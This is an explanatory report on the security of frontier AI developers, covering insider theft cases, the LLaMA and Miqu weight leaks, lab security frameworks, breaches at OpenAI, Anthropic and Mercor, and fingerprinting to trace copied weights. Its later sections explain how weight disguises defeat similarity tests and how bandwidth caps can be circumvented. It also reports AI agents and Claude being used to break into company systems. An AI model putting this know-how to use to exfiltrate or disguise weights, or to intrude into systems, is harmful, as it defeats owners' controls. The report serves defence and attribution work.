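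Prosecutors said that after the arrest, the Saudi consulate offered to help arrange bail and a Saudi military official paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country. The defence said the official was his wife's brother-in-law and that she left because of her visa, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Even without the family tie, help after an arrest is weak evidence of what someone intended beforehand, and consulates often assist citizens in jail.

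Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The defence gave the court 46 letters of support. Its published arguments have dealt more with Alfozan's character and ties to the United States than with the recorder.

Magistrate judge Alex Tse refused to release Alfozan on 19 October, asking whether the Saudi government would repay him if he fled and lost his bond. On 24 November, Tse approved his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay half, and three old friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

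Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, will preside at the trial. Constantin (2026) reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* that at a hearing on 17 November, Chhabria worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors were contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

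## Weights that reached the public: LLaMA and Miqu

The accused employees at Google, xAI and OpenAI allegedly took documents, code and recordings, not model weights. But weights have leaked through other people with legitimate access. In March 2023 someone put Meta's LLaMA models on a file-sharing network, and in January 2024 an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online under the name Miqu. Both developers had already sent copies to outsiders, so neither leaker had to get past internal defences.

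### LLaMA

Meta introduced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and described it as "further democratizing access" to AI research, CyberScoop reported. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Those researchers received the files themselves, not just access through a website, so they could copy them.

In early March a link to a torrent of the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy for the owner to take down. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The proposal also included Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine interpreted as mocking the approval process.

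According to Analytics India Magazine, the leaker, known only as llamanon, left a unique identifier meant to help trace leaks in the material, apparently by mistake. If the identifier was there, Meta could have looked up who had received that copy, though not necessarily who had leaked it. The magazine reported that Meta took no visible action in the first few days and the torrent stayed available. A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company aimed to share such models with researchers to help evaluate them.

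Meta was already giving the weights away, so it probably lost little revenue, but it did lose control over who used them and for what. Stanford researchers soon trained a version of LLaMA to follow instructions and called it Alpaca. They held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a commentary on the leak. Alpaca shows how useful LLaMA's weights were, but it is weak evidence of what the leak added, because Meta had meant the weights for university researchers.

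*Runaway LLaMA* found it ironic that people with bad intentions would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers kept to Meta's rules. It still favoured openness, arguing that earlier open models had done far more good than harm. That judgement was about the models of early 2023 and applies poorly to today's much more capable ones.

### Miqu

Miqu also spread through a link on 4chan. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most early tests by users. In some tests it beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model that Mistral had not released, and in one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

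Users suspected that the model came from Mistral. Some thought the company had leaked it on purpose, because it often released models without fanfare, while others suspected a rogue employee or customer, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. The name could be read as short for "Mistral quantised" (stored at lower precision). None of this was strong evidence, because anyone can choose a suggestive file name and several companies could have trained a model that scored about as well.

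Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked Miqu, a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Mistral had built that model by retraining Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. Miqu was therefore a leaked derivative of a model whose weights Meta itself had released for download.

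Mensch did not name the employee or the customer, or say whether the watermark had led Mistral to them. Dataconomy (2024) quoted him describing the old model as one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", a description that would make it hard to claim the model as a trade secret.

Mistral's public response was mild. On Miqu's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, Mensch proposed an edit titled *Might consider attribution*. One user replied asking him to release "the whole thing", now that the secret was out. The request made technical sense, since a quantised copy is easier to run but a worse starting point for further training. Another user, furious with people who celebrated the leak, called Miqu a stolen model and said such behaviour drives developers away from open source.

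Mistral had more to lose than Meta because it sold access to its models, and Miqu gave people a free alternative that was about as good. But the leaked model was already old, and Mistral at least got publicity from the leak by asking for credit.

### What individually marked copies would have changed

Each recipient's copy of LLaMA apparently carried a different identifier, but the model leaked anyway. The identifier could help Meta cut off the leaker or take legal action, but it could not help recover the weights. Marking copies might deter recipients who know about it, though a careful leaker would also know to look for the mark.

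Mensch did not say whether Miqu's watermark differed between customers. A mark shared by every copy would prove only that the model was Mistral's, while a separate mark for each customer would point to the one whose copy leaked. That customer would then have to search its own records for the employee who leaked it. Mistral had only a few early customers, so it might have found the right one without a mark by asking them.

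Where a developer puts the mark affects how easily it can be found or removed. Deleting a file that accompanies the weights removes any identifier stored in it. A mark spread through the weights is harder to spot, but two recipients can compare their copies to see where they differ. Rounding can also damage it. On Miqu's page, one user wondered whether the leaker had escaped the watermark by quantising the model. Another answered that Mistral had given its partners an already quantised version, though someone might have compressed the smaller files again. If Mistral added the mark after its own rounding, the original leaked file would still carry it, but recompression might remove it.

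Marking individual copies works better for customers and research partners than for a developer's own staff. Employees often share one copy, so a thief who takes it directly has the same file as everyone else.

### How size affects theft and defence

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. The table compares a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second with one that the owner has capped at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

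| Material | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 65 billion weights, two bytes each, like the largest LLaMA model | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 70 billion weights, half a byte each, like a quantised Miqu | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| An archive of source code | 50 MB | under a second | under 7 minutes |

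A 93-day delay uses up much of the stolen model's short lead over free models. It also gives the owner three months to notice the transfer, though this helps only if somebody checks. xAI found Xuechen Li's alleged uploads quickly enough to have stopped such a transfer, but Google took so long to find Ding's that a thief under the same cap could have copied the model six times.

Thieves can cut the wait from 93 days to 46 by rounding the weights to half a byte each before sending them. If the cap applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls ten machines can send a tenth of the file from each and finish in nine days, so the owner needs to limit the total across all machines. A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out of the building.

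Systems that answer customers are harder to restrict because they must send their answers out. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 simultaneous users receiving 50 tokens a second each. A popular chatbot needs far more capacity, so its owner has to set a higher limit or find a way to distinguish answers from weights.

Source code and documents are small enough to get through any practical cap on outgoing traffic. Making a 50-megabyte archive take a week to send would require a limit below one kilobit per second, which is too slow for ordinary email. Such caps can protect weights, but they do little to protect the kind of material that Ding took and Li allegedly took. They also would not have prevented the LLaMA or Miqu leaks, because the owners had sent those weights out themselves.

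### What the laboratories say they do

Anthropic was using the size of its weights as a defence by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The company called these limits preliminary and did not publish the rate. It hoped to lower them until a thief would struggle to copy the weights unnoticed, even after breaking into much of its network. To set the limits, it had already had to work out what data was leaving and why, which it found useful for detecting intrusions.

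Anthropic also requires employees who need the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A stolen password alone would not get someone past these checks, but an employee with a plausible reason and a trusting colleague might get through. Colleagues readily do each other favours, as the intern who scanned Ding's badge at Google did.

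These measures are among more than 100 new controls. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) still lists the non-binding plans it published in October 2024, some of which covered more than weights. The plans included fake weights as bait, research tools that work without direct access to the real weights, separate permissions for training techniques and settings, and regular sweeps of its premises for surveillance devices. The last two address threats that a bandwidth limit cannot, such as a hidden recorder or the theft of a page of settings.

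In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. In a separate roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aimed by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. That could help with stolen code as well as weights. By October it had also built a prototype research environment with extreme security, mainly to find out how much it would slow people down. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

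Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's security levels to match a model's protection to its capabilities. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders, such as dedicated insider risk teams and background checks. Once a model has substantially accelerated AI research, the framework recommends level 3, which adds measures to stop one person from getting access alone and to prevent data from leaving.

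The levels are recommendations, and Google DeepMind can accept less if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the higher standard but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement. Google DeepMind also gives an odd reason for stopping at level 3 for such models: it expects models combined with workflows to speed up research more than models alone. It treats this as a reason not to spend more on guarding weights, though it is equally a reason to guard the code that runs those workflows.

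OpenAI's commitments are more general. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets thresholds called High and Critical for dangerous abilities. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, reaching High triggers security controls, but OpenAI had yet to specify its responses to Critical. In December 2025 OpenAI listed stricter controls on access and outgoing data among its defences, according to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*.

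In August 2026 OpenAI announced tighter controls for its Astra model, including monitoring the model's actions during training and testing, and recommending security controls to outside organisations that test it. The recommended controls are relevant to leaks like LLaMA and Miqu, which came from outside recipients, but they are weaker than conditions of access. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that it was unclear whether OpenAI would make the August measures permanent.

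### The insiders these commitments leave out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic insiders", people who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. Despite the word "sophisticated", the definition depends on a person's access rather than their skill.

Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The two-person rule still applies to these employees, as it does to everyone who asks for the weights, but Anthropic does not claim to be highly protected against them. When it announced the ASL-3 measures, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

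The definition also raises a problem about cloud providers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the standard's promised protection from corporate espionage teams must cover teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic runs its models on other companies' machines, and some of those companies' staff may be able to reach the weights. Anthropic says these partners must have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access. But if Anthropic counts a partner's engineers as sophisticated insiders, the standard does not cover them.

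The 2026 policy discusses employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. It recommends that, once models can automate research, developers prevent even these people from using AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this industry-wide recommendation alone, and its own plan for that stage relies on records and monitoring.

Google DeepMind does not exclude a class of insider in the same way, but at level 2+ its framework lists no measures against a single authorised person acting alone. Google DeepMind also considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now against employees who might misuse a model's dangerous abilities. Ding had permission to read the documents he stole, so his case is a reason for caution about both misuse and theft, though they are different problems.

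LLaMA and Miqu are confirmed leaks, but neither is a confirmed case of an employee stealing the weights of the developer's best current model. LLaMA was new, but Meta had already given it to outside researchers, and Miqu was an old model leaked by an employee of a customer. A developer's own employee could steal its best weights without the public learning of it, because approved access would leave a log entry that looked like ordinary work. The developer would have to recognise the theft and then choose to disclose it.

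## Intruders from outside: OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026

The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu had been given the files by Meta and Mistral, directly or through an employer. Outside intruders start with no access, and those known to have broken into leading AI developers did not come close to the weights. In 2023 a hacker read OpenAI employees' discussions of their technology. In 2026 a security start-up got into Anthropic's business systems, and criminals breached Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. In all three cases, the intruders reached systems where people discuss the models or keep records about them.

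### The OpenAI forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology, and took details about the design of its AI from their posts. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. The public learned of it only on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times published an account based on two people familiar with the intrusion.

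The public does not know which techniques the posts described. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when no competitor had a model as good, so even a rough account of its methods could have helped a rival. Such an account would probably have been much less useful by the time the story came out.

OpenAI's executives decided not to announce the breach publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, as Verdict reported. They did not tell the FBI either, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*.

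The absence of customer data is a fair reason not to alarm customers, but it has little to do with whether to call the FBI, since the stolen material was OpenAI's own technology. OpenAI's belief that the hacker was acting alone is more relevant, but the company has not published its evidence, and a private individual could still sell what he found. The FBI was better placed than OpenAI to check that belief because it can demand records from internet companies and consult intelligence agencies.

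Some employees took the intrusion as a warning that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to prevent such a theft. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had leaked other information. He called the firing politically motivated, but the company said his security concerns had not led to it. OpenAI also rejected his description of the intrusion and said it had dealt with the incident and reported it to the board before he joined.

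OpenAI was more open about an attempt the following year. In October 2024 it announced that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent phishing emails to its employees, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI said the attempt failed. Its evidence for the link to China included an assessment from an outside source that it called credible but did not name. The emails also carried malware that security researchers had tentatively associated with Chinese-speaking hackers. This evidence reasonably supports OpenAI's suspicion, but it does not show who the senders worked for.

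### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, founded it in 2026. In October, Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents had exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral did this under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, so the case is a disputed test rather than an alleged theft.

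*Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This is compatible with the 12-hour figure if Cathedral started counting when its agents turned to the third-party software, but that figure makes the whole effort sound easier than it was.

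According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. These held business contact details for some customers and partners, and some basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

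That denial, as reported, did not cover the transcripts or the Slack messages. The hacker who got into OpenAI's forum in 2023 took the same sort of material, and employees can reveal a technical secret in a message without attaching any code. The list of salaries and offers is more obviously useful, because a rival could see what it would cost to hire the people who know the rest of the company's secrets.

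An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off access the same day (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Google took far longer to discover Ding's uploads. However, "some" implies that Anthropic missed other activity, and a few hours can be enough to copy many messages. Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's report. Neither company has named the vendors.

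Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral's draft called the result a "wake-up call" for American business, because flaws in ordinary software had exposed one of the most advanced companies in the country. Anthropic said that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the "absolute minimum" (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

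Each company benefits if people believe its version. Cathedral has contracts with at least three federal agencies and a valuation of $1.4 billion, and an alarming report advertises its product. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly played a part in its public falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic asks customers to trust it with their data. Comparing Cathedral's records of what its agents did with Anthropic's logs would easily settle the dispute about the rules, but neither company has published its records.

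Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found significant problems. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is a risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. 凤凰网 reported that an Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September had also criticised the company's reliance on conventional commercial software.

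An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind. That is a reasonable inference about China's ability, but it is not evidence that anyone from China got in. Anthropic says it has found no sign that anyone except Cathedral used these flaws.

In a similar exercise weeks earlier, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to find flaws that exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. The hackers described the industry's security as inadequate.

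### Mercor and the LiteLLM package

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It can therefore hold material from several competitors, and an intruder who breaks into Mercor could take that material without breaching the developers' own systems.

In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software package that connects applications to AI services and is normally downloaded millions of times a day. The code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it. It was found and removed within hours, but it affected more than 2,500 organisations, according to the OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026). This is a supply-chain attack, in which intruders compromise a product to reach its users. BeyondMachines'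 *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* reports that TeamPCP gained the means to tamper with LiteLLM by first compromising another tool, a scanner that looks for security flaws.

Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside specialists were investigating (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It did not confirm what the intruders had taken. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, and put it up for auction. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

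The samples suggest that the gang had real data. The claimed total of four terabytes is less reliable, because an extortionist gains by exaggerating and much of the data could be video. Reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed in early April. Even so, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

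If the thieves did get customers' datasets, a rival could learn which skills a developer was paying experts to teach its models and how those experts were told to judge answers. The rival could also train on the examples, though many developers can buy similar work from Mercor or its competitors.

Information from the breach helped a group of outsiders gain unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware reported that the group worked out where the model was online from what it had learned about Anthropic's file systems and its naming of earlier models. The incident shows that even mundane details such as file names can be worth stealing, although using a model this way is different from copying its weights.

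### How investigators identify an outsider

An outsider leaves no personnel file or badge record. Investigators start with the traces of the attack and compare them with earlier ones.

| Clue | What it can suggest | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers and internet addresses | The same people ran an earlier attack from the same machines | Attackers rent servers, share them and route traffic through other people's computers |
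| Tools | A group known for using this malware was involved | Groups sell, copy and leak their tools |
| Working hours | The intruders live in a certain time zone or keep a country's holidays | People work at night, and software can run at any hour |
| Targets | The attack served somebody who wanted this information | Several states, companies and criminals may want the same thing |

Several clues that agree are stronger evidence than any one of them, provided the clues are independent. A shared server and shared malware may both come from the same criminal supplier, and so count as only one clue. An intruder can also imitate another group. The hours an intruder keeps have become less informative now that AI agents can carry out much of an attack at any time of day.

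Even a correct match may identify only a group. Public reports on TeamPCP, for example, do not give its members' legal identities. Finding out who paid or directed the intruders is usually the hardest step, because payments and orders seldom appear in the victim's logs. OpenAI's executives made a judgement about this step in 2023 when they concluded that their hacker had no government ties.

Even the group responsible for the Mercor breach is uncertain. Lapsus$ claimed the data, but the evidence pointed to TeamPCP, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. Both could be involved, since researchers at the security company Wiz said TeamPCP had started working with Lapsus$ and other extortion groups. One group may have collected the passwords and another used them. A gang can also claim somebody else's attack to frighten its next victim.

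When the suspect is an employee, investigators have more evidence, such as the badge records and laptop in the Ding case. They may never obtain a foreign intruder's computer, where they would expect to find drafts, messages and the stolen files.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and it linked the hackers with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state. The Express Tribune reported that Beijing denied any involvement. Anthropic ran the service, so it could examine the hackers' instructions as well as the effects on victims. That makes its account of the attack more credible than a victim's reconstruction would be. But "high confidence" is Anthropic's own rating of its conclusion about who backed the hackers, and outsiders cannot check it without the underlying evidence.

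### Broad sweeps and searches for named projects

The malicious code in LiteLLM searched any machine that installed it for passwords, cloud access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Logs of such a sweep typically show a burst of activity in which one program reads the same kinds of file on every machine. The choice of files doesn't depend on the victim's business, so a bank's logs would show much the same pattern as an AI developer's.

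When an intruder is looking for a particular project, the logs may show searches for a code name, repeated visits to one team's folders, and downloads that skip larger or more accessible files nearby. These traces suggest the intruder already knew what to look for, which matters when investigators try to infer why the files were taken. They are harder to spot during the intrusion because an employee doing ordinary work can leave the same traces.

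An intrusion can begin indiscriminately and then become targeted. TeamPCP's sweep collected keys from thousands of organisations, and whoever held those keys could then choose which organisations to enter. An investigator who saw only the sweep would conclude that Mercor was a random victim, while one who saw only the later theft might think the attackers had wanted AI training data from the start.

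Missing search terms are weak evidence that an intruder had no specific target. Many systems do not record searches, and an intruder can copy an entire message archive and search it elsewhere.

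## Matching a suspect model to its source: the Pangu and Qwen dispute

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B while claiming to have trained it from scratch. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen2.5-14B for anyone to download, so nobody alleged a break-in or a disloyal employee. The group cited a statistical resemblance between the two models, and Huawei denied that Pangu was derived from Qwen. A developer whose secret weights had leaked would need the same kind of evidence to recognise them in a rival's product.

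### The resemblance and the denial

Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that HonestAGI posted its analysis on GitHub on 4 July and that Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, rejected it the next day. The analysis's author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to Zhang (2025). The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), lists six names but no affiliation other than HonestAGI.

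A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights, about five times as many as Qwen2.5-14B, which uses all its weights for every token. HonestAGI suspected "upcycling", in which a developer copies the blocks of a smaller model to serve as experts in a larger one and then trains the larger model further.

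Yoon and colleagues compared the models' attention weights, which let a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer has four attention matrices (grids of weights), called query, key, value and output. For each matrix, they calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average. This gave them four curves per model, one for each kind of matrix, running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and calculated how strongly the two models' curves correlated, stretching the shorter curve if one model had fewer layers. A correlation of 1 means that the curves have the same shape, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

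Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored an average of 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also found that the curves of the known relatives it checked stayed close. These included a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from the smaller Qwen-1.8B.

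Noah's Ark Lab said that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged using open-source code, but said that this was common practice and that it had followed the licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025). The use of open-source code does not settle where the weights came from, since a developer can use another company's published code and still train its own weights from scratch. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survives.

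The main objection to the measure is that independently trained models can also score high. The measure reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number, so it compares models using only four curves of a few dozen points each. If these curves change gradually with depth, any two that rise towards the last layer will correlate strongly. HonestAGI's own figures give some support to this objection. Pairs of models within Alibaba's Qwen family scored from 0.4 to 0.9, a spread that Yoon and colleagues considered natural even for models with the same training infrastructure and methods. Another developer using a similar architecture and training method might get a similar curve without copying any weights.

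However, the measure reached 99.6% accuracy in an outside test. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, applied it to LeaFBench, a collection of public models with known origins. But those models come from only seven base models, so the measure could still fail on models from a developer outside those families.

HonestAGI also argued that its fingerprint must be very robust because the resemblance had survived Huawei's training on a reported 13 trillion tokens. This argument is circular because it assumes that Pangu started from Qwen. The score is a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it does not prove descent. Both models are public, so outsiders can apply more demanding tests. *AWM*, for example, was designed to distinguish models trained from scratch from those derived from other models, including by upcycling. Huawei could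 also release checkpoints from the first days of training. If Pangu started from random weights, the earliest checkpoints should not resemble Qwen.

### Why comparing the raw weights can fail

The simplest way to compare two models is to write out their weights as two long lists and calculate the cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the lists (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

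cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A similarity of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two independently trained models usually score close to 0, because each started from its own random numbers. A copy that has been lightly trained further scores close to 1.

A thief can defeat this test without training the model further. To calculate how much one token attends to another, a model multiplies the first token's vector by the query matrix and the second token's vector by the key matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. In a simple example, the vectors have two entries, the query matrix leaves them unchanged, and the key matrix doubles the first entry. The thief multiplies both matrices by a third matrix that rotates every vector by 90 degrees.

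| | Original rows | Rows after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix Q | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, −1) and (1, 0) |
| Key matrix K | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, −2) and (1, 0) |
| Product QKᵀ, which attention uses | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |

Written out as lists, the two query matrices are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1, 0). Their dot product is 0, so their cosine similarity is 0, and the two key matrices also score 0. Yet the model behaves exactly as before. For the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0), for example, the attention score is 2 in both versions. The score depends only on the query matrix times the transposed key matrix (with its rows and columns swapped), and the rotation R cancels out of that product:

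(QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

Analysts therefore look for invariants, quantities that such a disguise does not change. Singular values are the most common choice. A two-by-two matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are the distances from the centre of the ellipse to its furthest and nearest points. The key matrix in the example has singular values of 2 and 1 before and after the rotation. Singular values also remain useful after some further training because, by Weyl's inequality, none of them can shift by more than the largest singular value of the change to the matrix.

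But the thief can also disguise the copy by rescaling columns. If he multiplies the first column of Q by 10 and divides the first column of K by 10, the product QKᵀ stays the same, but the singular values of Q change from 1 and 1 to 10 and 1. Comparing the singular values of the product is safer, because they are still 2 and 1.

HonestAGI's measure is vulnerable to an even simpler trick. Multiplying a layer's query matrix by 3 and dividing its key matrix by 3 leaves the output unchanged, but it triples the spread of the query weights and cuts the spread of the key weights to a third. A copier could change the whole curve by using a different factor in each layer, so a low score would not clear a suspect who knew about the test.

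Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use rotary position encodings, which limit these disguises. After multiplying by the query and key matrices, the model rotates each result by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. This puts an extra rotation between Q and Kᵀ, so a disguise cancels only if applying it before or after that rotation gives the same result. In the example, the 90-degree turn still works because two rotations in a plane can be done in either order, but stretching one column fails because the order changes the result.

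In a full-sized model, the position encoding rotates the query and key entries in pairs, at a different rate for each pair. A thief can rotate or evenly scale each pair but cannot freely mix one pair with another. Attention then uses a slightly different product for each distance between two tokens, so the plain product QKᵀ no longer fully describes what the model does. Its singular values are still a valid fingerprint, because disguises that cancel between Q and K leave the product unchanged, and reordering the model's internal dimensions only rearranges the product's rows and columns, which does not affect the singular values. The value and output matrices have no such rotation between them, so the thief has more freedom to disguise them.

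### Fingerprints in the weights

Boyi Zeng and colleagues introduced HuRef in 2024. It combines weight matrices with the vectors for a chosen set of tokens so that common disguises cancel out, then compares the results by cosine similarity. Tang, Wu and colleagues tested it in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models. With a similarity cut-off of 0.5, it recognised 93.9% of the related pairs and made no false matches.

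HuRef works poorly on heavily retrained models. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, scored only 0.26 against Llama 2, according to figures collected in *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025). Zhang, Xu and Zheng also found a way to fake a match by using a program to mutate the list of tokens over 100 generations, keeping the lists that made Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look most alike. The similarity of the two fingerprints rose from 28% to 95%, although neither model had changed. Anyone using a HuRef result as evidence should therefore check who chose the tokens.

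SELF avoids this problem by using the weights alone. For each of the first eight layers, it takes the 256 largest singular values of the query-key product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the product in the other order, QᵀK. It then adds up the differences between the two models' values, and a small total suggests a relationship. In the first tests, all the derived models were within 21 of their source, and all the unrelated ones were more than 34 away. The derived model farthest from its source was Qwen2.5-Coder, at 20.98, after extensive retraining on code.

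Zhang and colleagues tested the two main disguises on a small model, OPT-1.3B. Reordering its internal dimensions changed the query weights by a total of 2.7 million but moved the fingerprint by only 0.005. Mixing columns in all eight layers moved it by 0.026. This second disguise would mostly break a Llama or Qwen model, because those models use rotary encodings, while OPT-1.3B adds position information at the input. The algebra also covers the disguises that leave Llama and Qwen models working.

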